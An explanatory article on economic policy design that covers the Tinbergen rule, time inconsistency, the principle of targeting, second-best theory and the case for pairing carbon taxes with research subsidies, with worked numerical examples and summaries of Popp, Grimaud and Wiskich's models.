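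The same thing happens in the example if the second instrument's effect equals the first's multiplied by another uncertain factor, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The government should set the first instrument at 4 and not use the second. If the first cannot go above 3, the second becomes useful, but the government should set it at 0.8 rather than the full shortfall of 1. Adding it reduces the expected squared miss from 25 to 21.

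### Targets over time

Central banks often have one main instrument, the interest rate, and two targets, inflation and output. Yuan and Miller (2013), in *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, studied what such a bank can achieve in the long run. The bank in their model minimises a loss function of Theil's kind, summed over all future periods. Its choices must satisfy a *Phillips curve*, in which inflation depends on output, past inflation and expected inflation.

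If inflation and output eventually settle down, the Phillips curve becomes a fixed relation between the two. Yuan and Miller proved that the central bank can then reach both targets in the long run if and only if the targets satisfy that relation. Suppose, for example, that each percentage point of permanent inflation goes with an extra 0.1% of output. The bank can then have 2% inflation and 0.2% extra output, but not 2% inflation and 1% extra output. If it tries for the second pair, output will end up below target and inflation will generally end up above target.

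Brick houses have the same limitation, since they always provide two jobs per home. A government with too few instruments can still meet all its targets if it chooses target values that are possible together in the economy. There are infinitely many such pairs, but they usually don't include the pair people want.

A shortage of instruments can also make it hard for a government to keep its promises. *Time inconsistency* is an incentive to abandon an announced plan once other people have acted on it. Suppose a central bank promises low inflation, and unions and firms agree on modest wages because they believe it. The bank would also like more output than the economy normally produces. With wages already fixed, it can get some by letting prices rise faster than promised. Unions and firms can foresee this, so they agree on higher wages, and the country gets more inflation and no extra output.

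If the bank cares only about inflation, it has one instrument for one target. It hits that target in every period, lets output vary, and would gain nothing from a surprise. Yuan and Miller therefore find time inconsistency only where there are fewer instruments than targets. But a shortage of instruments is not enough to produce it. If inflation depends only on past inflation, the bank has no expectations to exploit. The plan it chooses today will still be best later, even though it may be unable to reach both targets.

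Yuan and Miller also argue that economists have blamed time inconsistency for a problem caused by the shortage of instruments. Most of the literature attributes inflation that stays above its target to broken promises. In 1985, the American economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government should appoint a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does. In Rogoff's model, Yuan and Miller would instead keep society's weight on inflation and give the bank a lower output target that the economy can sustain, which eliminates the excess inflation.

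This disagreement is partly about the term "time inconsistency". Yuan and Miller say Rogoff's model has none because everything happens within one period. But unions and firms in that model commit to wages before the bank acts, so the bank faces the temptation described above. Both sides agree that an overly ambitious output target causes the excess inflation, and a modest target removes it.

### Several policymakers

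Unions and firms make decisions too, and in 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas objected that Tinbergen's method ignores this. The method treats the economy as a fixed set of equations, but people who foresee a policy may change their behaviour, which changes the equations. Acocella and his co-authors responded by modelling everyone who can react as having their own targets and instruments, and then applying Tinbergen's count to each of them.

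A union that sets money wages and cares only about what those wages will buy has one instrument and one target. It will adjust wages to match whatever inflation the central bank produces, so the bank has no influence on real wages. If the union also dislikes inflation, it has two targets but still only one instrument, so it can't fully achieve both. It will accept some change in real wages to hold inflation down, and the bank's policy can then affect real wages. Economists had found both results in separate models, and Acocella and Di Bartolomeo showed that one could predict them by counting the union's instruments and targets.

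The same method covers the treasury and the central bank that wanted different unemployment rates. They have no *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices that nobody would want to change while the others keep theirs, because each has enough instruments to insist on its own value. Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008), in *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations*, proved that this still holds when people correctly anticipate future policy. They went through the possible cases for a government and a central bank with one instrument each, including these:

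| Central bank cares about | Government cares about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inflation and output | inflation and output | both influence both outcomes |
| inflation | inflation and output | the bank gets the inflation it wants, and both influence output |
| inflation | output | each gets the value it wants |
| inflation | inflation, with a different target value | no equilibrium |

A government can make policy less effective by giving two authorities the same target. If the central bank targets inflation and the government targets output, both succeed. But if they both target inflation and disagree about the right rate, they cannot settle on an inflation rate, even though together they have enough instruments to meet two targets.

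The "no equilibrium" result is not a forecast, since real treasuries and central banks do settle on policies. The result is also fragile. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, found that in a widely used model of monetary policy, small changes in how people form expectations could make an equilibrium appear or disappear. The models also assume that each authority is willing to move its instrument as far as needed to hit its targets. If both authorities want to limit how far they move their instruments, that becomes another target for each, so neither has enough instruments to hit all its targets and an equilibrium exists.

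That equilibrium may still be bad. In the unemployment example, suppose the treasury wants a rate of 3%, the central bank wants 5%, and the rate will be 4% if neither acts. Each unit of public spending lowers unemployment by one percentage point, and each unit of higher interest rates raises it by the same amount.

If each authority's loss also includes the square of its own setting, the treasury stops at one unit of spending and the bank at one unit of higher interest rates. The two policies cancel, so unemployment is 4%, and each authority has a loss of 2. If both had done nothing, unemployment would also have been 4%, but each would have had a loss of 1. If the squared settings have only a tenth of the weight, each authority uses ten units and has a loss of 11, and unemployment is still 4%.

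## When does each market failure need its own instrument?

Economists turn market failures into targets by starting from the *first best*, the outcome society could reach if the government could correct every failure. In the first best, doing slightly more or less of anything would not make society better off. Each thing a firm can do more or less of, called a *decision margin*, therefore gives one condition that the first best must meet. A power company, for example, has one margin for how much coal it burns and another for how many engineers it employs to design better turbines.

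A firm expands an activity until doing a little more no longer adds to its profit. The best stopping point for society is where doing a little more no longer adds to overall welfare. The *wedge* on a margin is the gap between the private and the social value of doing a little more. Where the wedge is zero, the firm stops at the point that is best for society. The first best therefore sets one target for each distorted margin, which is to bring its wedge to zero. In Tinbergen's framework politicians choose the target values, but here they follow from the conditions for the first best.

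This works only if extra effort brings diminishing returns. With strong economies of scale, closing the wedges is not enough, because a small step in either direction may make things worse while a large one would make them better.

### A firm that pollutes and does research

Suppose there are many identical firms, and each chooses how much pollution to abate (*a*) and how much research to do (*r*). Each firm maximises

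τ*a* − *a*²/2 + *Ra* − *r*² + *sr*

The government taxes emissions at τ per unit, so each unit of abatement saves the firm τ. Abating *a* units costs *a*²/2 with the existing technology. Knowledge (*R*) cuts the cost of every unit by *R*, so the first few units may save the firm money even without the tax, for example by reducing fuel use. Doing *r* units of research costs the firm *r*², and the government subsidizes each unit at *s*.

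Firms learn from one another, so *R* is half the firm's own research plus half the average research of all firms. A firm that does one more unit of research keeps only half of the resulting knowledge, and the other half goes to other firms for free. The firm's neighbours also gain from its abatement without paying. Each unit of abatement is worth 10 to society.

One more unit of abatement is worth τ + *R* − *a* to the firm and 10 + *R* − *a* to society, so the wedge on abatement is 10 − τ. One more unit of research is worth *a*/2 + *s* − 2*r* to the firm, because half a unit of knowledge saves it *a*/2. It is worth *a* − 2*r* to society, because all the firms together save *a*. The wedge on research is *a*/2 − *s*. The tax and the subsidy do not appear in the social values because they only move money between the firms and the government.

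When all firms do the same amount of research, *R* equals *r*. The first best then requires 10 + *r* − *a* = 0 and *a* − 2*r* = 0, so *a* = 20 and *r* = 10. Welfare per firm is 10*a* − *a*²/2 + *ra* − *r*², which equals 100. A tax of 10 closes the wedge on abatement, and a subsidy of *a*/2, which equals 10, closes the wedge on research.

Solving the firm's two conditions for any tax and subsidy gives:

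*a* = (4τ + 2*s*)/3

*r* = (τ + 2*s*)/3

The two instruments affect abatement and research in different proportions, so the rank is two and the government can reach the first best. A higher tax also encourages research and a higher subsidy also encourages abatement, but each instrument can still close one wedge. The environment ministry can set the tax at 10 without information about research, while the research ministry has to know how much firms abate before it can set the subsidy. The problem is triangular, like that of the region whose panel houses created no local jobs. Tinbergen's objection to pairing instruments with targets concerned quantities such as employment, and it is weaker when the targets are wedges.

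### What one instrument can do

Without any policy, the firms in this model neither abate nor do research.

| Policy | Tax | Subsidy | Abatement | Research | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best subsidy alone | 0 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 10 | 0 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 77.8 |
| Best tax alone | 12 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Tax and subsidy | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

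A tax of 10 prices emissions correctly, but firms still do too little research because they ignore what others learn from it. Their technology is therefore worse than it should be, which makes abatement more expensive, so they abate only 13.3 units instead of 20.

When the tax is the only instrument, the best rate is 12, which is more than the harm of 10. At a tax of 10, the last unit of abatement costs exactly what it is worth, so raising the tax slightly loses almost nothing on abatement. The higher tax also makes research more profitable, because better technology is more useful to a firm that abates more. Each extra unit of abatement brings a quarter of a unit of research. When abatement is 16, the wedge on research is 8, so that quarter of a unit is worth 2 to other firms, and adding this to the harm of 10 gives the best tax of 12.

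The same reasoning gives a best subsidy of 15. When abatement is 10, the knowledge spillover alone justifies a subsidy of 5, and each unit of research also brings one unit of abatement, worth 10 to the neighbours. This subsidy brings research to its first-best level, but welfare is only 50. Firms have the knowledge to abate 20 units cheaply, but without a tax they stop at 10, where further abatement no longer pays for itself.

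In this example a tax does better on its own than a subsidy, but that depends on the cost of research. If research cost 0.6*r*² instead of *r*², the best tax alone would give welfare of 133, the best subsidy alone 250, and the two together 300. A weak version of the missing instrument can also help a great deal. With the original costs, if voters will accept a tax of no more than 4, combining that tax with a subsidy of 13 gives welfare of 82, slightly more than the best tax alone.

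### Correcting a distortion at its source

Economists developed the case for giving each market failure its own instrument while debating tariffs. Governments had long used tariffs to help domestic industries, and some market failures seemed to justify this. In 1963 Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami argued that a small trading country should correct a domestic distortion at its source. Panagariya (2006), in *Bhagwati and Ramaswami*, writes that their article established the case for free trade even when the domestic economy has such distortions. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* credits the article with introducing the *principle of targeting*, but Liu and Shiell (2011), in *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?*, trace the idea to a 1960 article by Bhagwati and Harry Johnson.

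Suppose a small country can import lamps at €10 each. At that price, its own factories make 10,000 lamps and its consumers buy 20,000. Each €1 increase in the price raises domestic production by 1,000 lamps and reduces consumption by 1,000. Each lamp made domestically also gives nearby workshops knowledge worth €2.

A production subsidy of €2 a lamp raises output by 2,000. The workshops gain €4,000, and the extra lamps cost €2,000 more to make than to import, so the country is €2,000 better off. A tariff of €2 has the same effect on production, but it also raises the price in the shops, so consumers buy 2,000 fewer lamps, which they valued at more than the €10 import price. The resulting loss of €2,000 cancels the gain. The best tariff is €1, which makes the country €1,000 better off.

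*Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) gives a general formula in which the best tariff equals the wedge on the distorted activity multiplied by how much that activity changes when imports fall by one unit. In the example, cutting imports by two lamps raises production by one, so the tariff should be €1, half the €2 wedge. If the government already pays a production subsidy of €2, the wedge is zero and so is the best tariff. Costinot and Werning consider trade policy an imprecise way to correct a domestic problem.

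Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, a working paper that he published in 1971, extended the principle to every kind of distortion in a trading economy. He started from the conditions for the first best. Take a country with two goods, cloth and wheat. Its producers can make more cloth by growing less wheat, its traders can exchange wheat for cloth abroad, and its consumers are willing to give up some wheat for more cloth. In the first best, the rate of exchange between the two goods is the same in all three cases, and the country produces as much as its workers and machines allow. Bhagwati defined a distortion as a failure of one of these conditions and found the best instrument for each:

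| Where the distortion lies | Example of a cause | Best instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign trade | The country is large enough to affect world prices | Tariff |
| Production | One industry benefits another without payment | Tax or subsidy on production |
| Consumption | Sellers add the same premium to home-made and imported goods | Tax or subsidy on consumption |
| Use of labour | Wages differ between industries for no good reason | Tax or subsidy on labour in one industry |

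Bhagwati also ranked the alternatives. For a production distortion, a small tariff or a small labour subsidy is better than no intervention, while a consumption tax does not help.

The same ranking applies when the government simply chooses a target. If a country wants to make a certain quantity of steel for its army, the cheapest way is a production subsidy, just as it would be if steelmaking had spillovers. If it wants to limit imports for self-sufficiency, the cheapest way is a tariff. Bhagwati called this duality "remarkable", and it gives the two versions of the Tinbergen rule a common basis. The best instrument is the one that acts directly on the variable in question, whether the target comes from a politician or from a market failure.

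Agnar Sandmo brought a similar result into tax theory in 1975. He studied a government that has to raise revenue by taxing goods, one of which pollutes, and found that the harm from pollution enters only the formula for the tax on the polluting good, as a term added to the ordinary revenue tax. Dixit (1985), in *Tax policy in open economies*, recognised this as an example of the principle of targeting. Kopczuk (2003), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, proved that this result holds whatever other taxes the government uses, as long as it can tax the polluting good directly. The government can add a Pigouvian tax to the price of the good and then choose its other taxes as if there were no pollution, while counting the revenue from the Pigouvian tax. His proof leaves out tax evasion, administrative costs and effects on the wider economy.

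The Pigouvian part of the tax need not equal the harm. McKitrick (2024) points out in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing* that Sandmo's result requires adjusting this part for what the tax system costs society. If raising one more euro costs society €1.25, a harm of €10 justifies a Pigouvian tax of €8.

Liu and Shiell deny that any such principle exists. They argue that a direct tax on pollution looks better only because economists usually compare a government that has both this tax and a general sales tax with one that has only the sales tax. Two instruments can never do worse than one. They think a fair test would allow the government one tax in each case.

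In an example with the same structure as Liu and Shiell's simplest case, three goods each sell 11 units without tax, and sales of each fall by one unit for every €1 of tax. One of the goods pollutes, and the government needs €30. It can raise this with a general tax of €1 on all three goods or a narrow tax of €5 on the polluting good alone. The narrow tax prevents four more units of pollution, but because it is so high, consumers lose €11 more in benefits from purchases they no longer make. It is therefore better only if each unit of pollution does more than €2.75 of harm. Liu and Shiell also drew 1,000 random sets of market sizes and pollution rates for each of several levels of harm. The general tax was better in 801 sets at the lowest level and 92 at the highest.

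Their result is correct, but Kopczuk's theorem applies to governments with enough instruments, and a government that has to raise €30 and limit pollution with a single tax has one too few. The principle of targeting is good advice about which instrument to add, but it doesn't cover which one to keep if there can be only one. The two-failure model doesn't settle that choice either, because the answer there changed with the cost of research.

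### When one wedge has to stay open

The *second best* is the best outcome available when the government cannot close every wedge. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of it in 1956, and Gradoz (2025) recounts in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* that Harry Johnson encouraged them. Lipsey and Lancaster's main result was that if one condition for the first best cannot hold, satisfying the others may not raise welfare. In the two-failure model, if the government has only a tax, lowering it from 12 to 10 closes the wedge on abatement completely but reduces welfare from 80 to 77.8.

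Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, restates their original example. A country makes one good and imports two others, and it cannot remove the tariff on one of the imports. The best tariff on the other import then depends on how the three goods are related, and is not generally the first-best tariff of zero. If the stuck tariff is on cars and the other import is petrol, the country should subsidise petrol, because the tariff makes people buy too few cars and cheaper petrol would lead them to buy more. If people treat all three goods as substitutes, the second tariff should lie between zero and the first. If the second import complements the home-made good, its tariff should be higher than the first.

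The best setting for one instrument therefore depends on how far the others are from their own best settings. In the two-failure model, if the subsidy is stuck at *s*, the best tax is 12 − *s*/5. With no subsidy, the best tax is 12. With a subsidy of 10, it is 10, which equals the harm. With a subsidy of 20, it is only 8, because firms are already doing too much research and a higher tax would encourage more. This dependence disappears only when two parts of the economy don't affect each other. If the firms' research were unrelated to pollution, the best tax would be 10 whatever the subsidy. Lipsey knows of few demonstrated cases of such separation.

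Lipsey also objects to Bhagwati's rule. He writes that attacking a distortion at its source is certain to help only in an "imaginary one-distortion world", and that a real government faces too many distortions to attack them all. Bhagwati's own paper contains part of this objection, in the proposition that reducing one distortion may not improve welfare if there is another in the system. The two results are compatible because the principle of targeting describes how to reach the first best, while the theory of the second best explains why removing only some distortions may not improve welfare.

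A government that knows other wedges exist, but not the direction of their effect, might still do best to follow the first-best rule. Lipsey discusses an argument for this by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Suppose the environment ministry knows that the research subsidy is fixed at either 0 or 20 and thinks both equally likely. A tax of 12 gives welfare of 80 in one case and 71.1 in the other, an average of 75.6. A tax of 8 has the same average. The first-best tax of 10 gives 77.8 in both cases. Ng's argument works here because the loss grows at an increasing rate as the tax moves away from its best value. Lipsey replies that losses do not always grow this way, and that very high tariffs do less additional damage with each further increase.

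Lipsey has a deeper objection to any exact calculation about research. Firms searching for a new technology do not know the odds of success, so two equally well-informed firms can sensibly place different bets. He concludes that nobody can work out the best level of research in advance, so the model's subsidy of 10 has no precise counterpart in a real economy. He prefers policies with narrower aims that people can check, such as cutting emissions by a given amount at the least cost, which is close to Tinbergen's short cut of setting fixed targets.

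### Margins, not causes

Several harms need only one tax if they share a margin, meaning that they can be reduced only by changing the same activity. If burning a tonne of coal does €10 of harm through carbon dioxide and €4 through soot, and the power company can reduce them only by burning less coal, the tax should be €14 a tonne. Costinot and Werning apply the same addition to tariffs. When a country has several reasons for a tariff, the best rate is the sum of the rates that each reason would justify.

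Now suppose a filter costing €1 per tonne of coal would remove all the soot. The two harms are no longer in fixed proportion, because the company can choose whether to filter. A coal tax of €14 gives it no reason to buy the filter, since it would pay the same tax with or without one, and the same is true at any other rate. Each tonne it burns therefore does €4 of harm that it could have prevented for €1. Separate taxes of €10 on the carbon and €4 on the soot would lead the company to fit the filter. Each tonne of coal would then cost it €11 in tax and filtering instead of €14, so it would burn somewhat more. This increase is socially desirable because each tonne does less harm.

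A single failure can also distort two decisions. Exhaust fumes depend on how far people drive and how clean their engines are. Suppose a dirty engine does 5 cents of harm per kilometre and a clean one does 1 cent. The clean engine costs €1,000 more but would prevent €4,000 of harm over 100,000 kilometres. If the government can measure the fumes, one tax on them is enough, because drivers can save money either by driving less or by buying the clean engine. If it can measure only distance, a tax of 5 cents per kilometre discourages driving but gives nobody a reason to buy the clean engine. The government then needs a second instrument, such as a levy on dirty engines. But a levy of €4,000 would be too high for someone who hardly drives.

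Sometimes the government cannot treat similar margins differently. Kopczuk mentions a 1976 example by Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski in which two people's consumption affects each other and the government has to tax both at the same rate. Similarly, suppose each flight does €10 of harm to the neighbours at one airport and €4 at another, but the law allows only one rate of noise tax. If both airports cut the same number of flights for each euro of tax, the best rate is €7, which is too low for the first airport and too high for the second. The first best requires two rates, even though there is only one market failure, noise.

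Bhagwati's example of unequal wages shows that even counting unmet conditions can overstate the number of instruments needed. Suppose factories must pay more than farms for the same kind of worker. Too few people then work in factories, so the country produces less than it could. It also produces the wrong mix of goods, because the higher wage makes factory goods too expensive. Bhagwati counts these as two distortions, but both come from a single decision about how many workers to hire in factories. A labour subsidy that offsets the wage gap corrects both.

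The general test is Tinbergen's rule, applied to wedges instead of targets. To be able to close any possible set of wedges on *n* margins, a government needs *n* independent instruments, but fewer may be enough for a particular set if one instrument acts on several margins in the same proportions as their wedges. A tax on fumes acts on driving and engines in the right proportions, but a tax on coal does not do so for coal and filters.

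### Overlapping instruments under a cap

A government can also apply too many instruments to the same margin. Under a *cap-and-trade* system, it issues a fixed number of emission permits, which firms can buy and sell. Hepburn (2010) notes in *Environmental policy, government, and the market* that European countries combine such a market with direct support for renewable energy.

Suppose the power and steel industries would each emit 100 tonnes without a policy, and cutting *x* tonnes costs either of them *x*²/2 euros. The government issues 160 permits. Each industry cuts 20 tonnes, the permit price is €20, and the cuts cost €400 in total. The government then offers power companies a further €20 for each tonne they cut. They now cut 30 tonnes and need 10 fewer permits. Steelmakers buy those permits and cut 10 tonnes instead of 20. The permit price falls to €10 and the total cost of the cuts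 rises to €500, but emissions are still 160 tonnes.

Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another. *Designing an effective climate-policy mix* (van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of such combinations and found the effect wherever governments added targets or standards for particular industries to a binding cap. It cites an assessment by Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl of a European plan to cut carbon dioxide by 25%. A quota that raised the share of renewable energy 10 percentage points above what the carbon market would have produced increased the cost of the plan by more than 60%, and the permit price fell from €41 to €16 a tonne.

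Unlike a permit price, a tax rate does not fall when one industry cuts more. If the government had used a tax of €20 a tonne instead of permits, the same subsidy would have led power companies to cut 40 tonnes while steelmakers still cut 20. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore recommend combining support for renewable energy with a tax if the aim is the largest possible cut, and directing that support at options too expensive for the tax alone to bring about. If €20 is the full harm from a tonne, the last tonne cut costs twice the harm it avoids, but if the tax is too low because voters would not accept more, the subsidy makes up some of the difference.

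The waterbed effect also depends on the cap staying fixed. If the government responds to a lower permit price by issuing fewer permits the next time, the subsidy will have reduced emissions. And if there are already more permits than firms need, a cut in one industry does not allow another to emit more.

Research support is still useful under a cap, because the cap fixes emissions but not how much research firms do. Suppose the government in the two-failure model replaces its tax with permits and issues just enough to make each firm abate 20 units. Without a subsidy, each firm does 5 units of research, permits cost 15, and welfare is 75. A research subsidy of 10 doubles research, lowers the permit price to 10 and raises welfare to 100. Emissions don't change, but better technology lets firms make the required cuts more cheaply.

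## Why do economists pair a price on emissions with support for research?

Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2005) argued in *A tale of two market failures* that climate change calls for a portfolio of policies, some to cut emissions and others to help people develop and adopt cleaner technology. They gave two reasons: emitters don't pay for the damage they cause, and knowledge from research spills over to others. The model of firms that pollute and do research is a simple version of their argument.

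The two failures also make each other worse. While emissions are free, inventors of cleaner machines find few customers. When imitators take much of the reward, inventors develop fewer such machines, so emissions stay expensive to cut. The gap between society's return on research and the investor's seems to be large. Popp (2006), in *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy*, reports that studies typically put the return on an extra dollar of research at 30 to 50% for society and 7 to 15% for the investor.

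Robert Stavins wrote in a 2010 essay for the environmental magazine Grist, "Two market failures require the use of two policy instruments." He was responding to a report in which three American think tanks proposed spending up to $25 billion a year on energy innovation instead of putting a substantial price on carbon. Stavins argued that only a carbon price could influence the millions of separate decisions that determine a country's emissions. But he thought a carbon price would not be enough on its own, because firms learn a great deal from each other's research even where patents are perfectly enforced.

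How much to emit and how much research to do are separate decisions, so the first-best outcome requires a policy instrument for each. But this doesn't show how much a government would lose by using only one. Stavins wrote that empirical analyses had repeatedly found the combination more cost-effective than either policy alone. However, the three studies he listed are simulations and theoretical models, and their results depend on assumptions about energy, research and the climate.

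### What research subsidies do without a carbon tax

David Popp, an American economist, asked whether research subsidies could replace limits on emissions, since politicians often find subsidies easier to support. He used ENTICE-BR, a model of the world economy that he built from William Nordhaus's DICE model, which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. ENTICE-BR covers 350 years from 1995 in ten-year steps. In the model, energy comes from fossil fuels or a carbon-free source such as wind or solar power, and research can make either the economy more energy-efficient or the carbon-free source cheaper.

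Popp represented knowledge spillovers by assuming that firms stop adding research when an extra dollar would still be worth four times as much to society as a dollar of ordinary investment. Research subsidies can narrow this gap. But he also assumed that half of any new energy research would employ scientists and engineers who would otherwise research something else. That other research has spillovers too, so society loses as much from giving up a dollar of it as from giving up four dollars of ordinary investment. The best subsidy therefore leaves energy research earning twice the return on ordinary investment.

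He then calculated the best carbon tax, which rises from $10.30 per tonne of carbon in 2005 to $72.59 in 2105, in 1990 dollars. That is roughly $3 and $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The table compares the policies. Research and emissions are for 2105, and welfare is the total gain in consumption over the 350 years, discounted to the present.

| Policy | Carbon-free energy research | Energy efficiency research | Emissions | Welfare gain |
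|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $3.43bn | $37.96bn | – | – |
| Research subsidies only | $5.16bn (+50%) | $49.53bn (+31%) | almost unchanged | $0.23tn |
| Carbon tax only | $3.61bn (+5%) | $38.89bn (+2%) | −15% | $2.31tn |
| Both | $5.67bn (+65%) | $51.00bn (+34%) | about the same as with the tax | $2.43tn |

Subsidies increase research far more than the tax does, but they hardly affect emissions or temperature. The tax alone achieves 95% of the possible welfare gain and the subsidies alone 9%. When Popp increased the subsidies to pay for as much research as the government would want if it also had the tax, their share rose only to 11%.

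Subsidies barely change the climate because they pay people to invent clean technology but give nobody a new reason to use it. In the model, carbon-free energy starts at $1,200 for the amount that fossil fuels supply per tonne of carbon, while the same amount from fossil fuels costs $276. Doubling the stock of knowledge cuts the carbon-free price by about a quarter, to around $900, which is still more than three times the price of fossil fuels. The tax raises the carbon-free share of energy by about five percentage points, while the subsidies leave it almost unchanged.

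The tax has little effect on research partly because it is so low. At first it adds less than 4% to the price of fossil energy, and Popp set his model so that a 1% rise in energy prices initially increases energy research by only 0.35%. A higher tax would induce more research.

The results only partly support the idea that each failure worsens the other. The two policies do reinforce each other's effect on research. In 2105, the tax adds $0.18 billion to carbon-free research without subsidies and $0.51 billion with them. But the subsidies increase welfare by $0.23 trillion on their own and by only $0.12 trillion when added to the tax, so the policies do not reinforce each other's effect on welfare.

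Popp also looked at a stricter policy that holds emissions at their 1995 level. As under any fixed cap, subsidies only reduce the cost of meeting the limit. They lower the carbon tax needed by 14% in 2005 and by 5% in 2025. In this model, the strict limit produces a net loss of $3.75 trillion without subsidies and $3.61 trillion with them. This result depends on DICE's assumptions about climate damage, which Popp acknowledged others might consider too low. Higher damage would justify a higher tax or a stricter limit, but research subsidies still would not be a substitute for either.

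His results were more sensitive to other assumptions:

- If new energy research does not take any scientists away from other work, subsidies alone raise welfare by more than the tax alone.
- If energy research has twice the social return of other research, subsidies alone gain $2.18 trillion, the tax alone $2.49 trillion and both together $4.21 trillion.
- If carbon-free energy starts at $400 instead of $1,200, it supplies 64% of the world's energy by 2105 without any policy, and 85% with the tax.

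Wind and solar power have become much cheaper since 2006, so the $400 case now looks more relevant than it did then. Even in that case, Popp found that subsidies did little without a policy aimed at emissions. His assumption about the supply of scientists matters more for the comparison between the two instruments. He had some evidence for it, since he had estimated in earlier work that about half of the energy research of the 1970s and 1980s displaced other research. He warned that welfare would fall if a government ignored this displacement and subsidised energy research until it earned no more than ordinary investment. He suggested training more scientists, and increasing research budgets slowly enough for the training to have an effect.

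### One tax and two subsidies

Grimaud, Lafforgue and Magné, in *Innovation markets in the policy appraisal of climate change mitigation*, extended Popp's model by adding a more detailed market for new ideas. In their model, an idea is worth the total profit it brings to everyone who uses it, but without a subsidy the inventor receives only 30% of this. They proved that the economy reaches the first best only if inventors in both fields of research receive the full value of their ideas and the carbon tax equals the damage from emissions. The best tax in their model starts at about $5 per tonne of carbon and reaches around $90 by 2100.

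They then changed one instrument at a time:

| | Carbon tax | Subsidy for efficiency research | Subsidy for carbon-free research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about energy efficiency | no change | up | no change |
| Knowledge about carbon-free energy | no change | no change | up |
| Use of fossil fuels | down | down | down |
| Use of carbon-free energy | up | down | up |
| Total energy use | down | up | up |
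| Price of energy | up | down | down |

The top three rows have the form of Tinbergen's table of targets and instruments. The three instruments are independent, whatever the size of their effects, because each stock of knowledge responds only to its own subsidy and the tax changes fossil fuel use. The problem is also triangular, so the research ministry can set both subsidies before anyone chooses the carbon tax.

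The lower rows show why voters might prefer subsidies. The full carbon tax makes energy 15% more expensive in 2100, while half the tax makes it 6% more expensive. The subsidies make energy cheaper, so people use more of it in total, but less of it comes from fossil fuels. The tax also reduces the price that owners of coal, oil and gas receive, so they bear part of its cost.

Grimaud and colleagues agreed with Popp that a carbon tax does little for research, but they used his parameter values, so their result is not independent evidence. Two of them soon disagreed with him about the value of subsidies. In *Second best analysis in a general equilibrium climate change model*, Grimaud and Lafforgue (2008) fitted a similar model to data for 2005 and concluded that research subsidies have a very large effect on welfare compared with the carbon tax. They also found that a subsidy for clean research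 can reduce fossil fuel extraction by more than the tax does, and that subsidies avoid the large losses that a tax imposes on earlier generations.

Much of the difference probably depends on whether energy research draws scientists away from other research. In Grimaud and Lafforgue's model it does not, and a dollar of energy research uses up only a dollar of output. Under the same assumption, Popp also found that subsidies alone beat the tax alone.

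Neither result justifies using only one instrument. In their 2008 journal article *Climate change mitigation policies*, Grimaud and Lafforgue asked whether research subsidies are preferable to a carbon tax. The first result they listed was that both help to limit climate change.

### Can a subsidy alone beat a tax alone?

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) makes the best-known case for giving research subsidies a large role. In their model, scientists choose between improving clean technology and improving dirty technology. If the two are good substitutes, working on the more advanced one is more profitable because it has the larger market. Dirty technology has a head start, so it attracts more scientists and moves further ahead. A government can break this cycle by subsidising clean research. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty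 technology, scientists choose it without a subsidy.

Their best policy still uses both instruments. A carbon tax alone could redirect the scientists, but it would have to be higher than the damage from emissions justifies, and it would make energy unnecessarily expensive in the meantime. If a research subsidy redirects the scientists, the government can base the tax only on the damage. This was one of the three studies Stavins cited in support of using two instruments.

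Later economists using similar models disagreed about which instrument is better if a government can use only one. In *Essays on modelling the economics of energy and the climate*, the economist Anthony Wiskich reports that Lemoine (2017) and Greaker and colleagues (2018) found subsidies better, while Hart (2019) found taxes far more important. Wiskich thinks the results differ mainly because Hart's model includes a non-energy sector and the other two don't.

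In a model with only clean and dirty energy, giving up fossil fuels means changing the whole economy, but energy actually accounts for about 4% of output. The model therefore exaggerates the cost of distorting the energy market by a factor of about 25, but not the damage from climate change. Because a carbon tax distorts the energy market, this error makes the tax look worse than it is.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose each extra unit of tax brings climate benefits of 6 and costs the economy an amount equal to the tax already in place. The best tax is then 6, which brings a net gain of 18. Suppose also that scientists will switch to clean research only if the government subsidises it or raises the tax to 9. A government with both instruments chooses a tax of 6 and a subsidy. A government with only the tax has to raise it to 9, which reduces the net gain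 from the tax by 4.5. A government with only the subsidy loses the whole gain of 18.

If the tax were four times as costly to the economy, the best tax would fall to 1.5 and its net gain would be only 4.5, which is all a government without a tax would lose. A government with only the tax would still have to set it 3 units above the best level, which would now cost 18.

Wiskich tested the explanation by running his model with and without the non-energy sector and measuring how far each single instrument fell short of the best combination. The loss from using only subsidies was 2.9 times the loss from using only a tax when the sector was included, but one-twentieth of it when the sector was left out. Since he changed only the structure of the economy, this is good evidence that the structure matters a great deal. The two-sector models may also favour subsidies because every scientist who moves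 into clean research must come from dirty research, which society wants less of.

In Wiskich's main scenario, the best policy starts with a tax of $60 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a subsidy for clean research. Without the subsidy, the tax has to start at $143 to attract enough scientists. A tax alone is still better than subsidies alone, which lose 3.3 times as much. But this ratio falls to 1.9 if energy makes up 5% of the economy instead of 4%. If people give less weight to the future, the two policies perform about equally well, because the tax imposes its costs early and prevents damage that mostly comes later.

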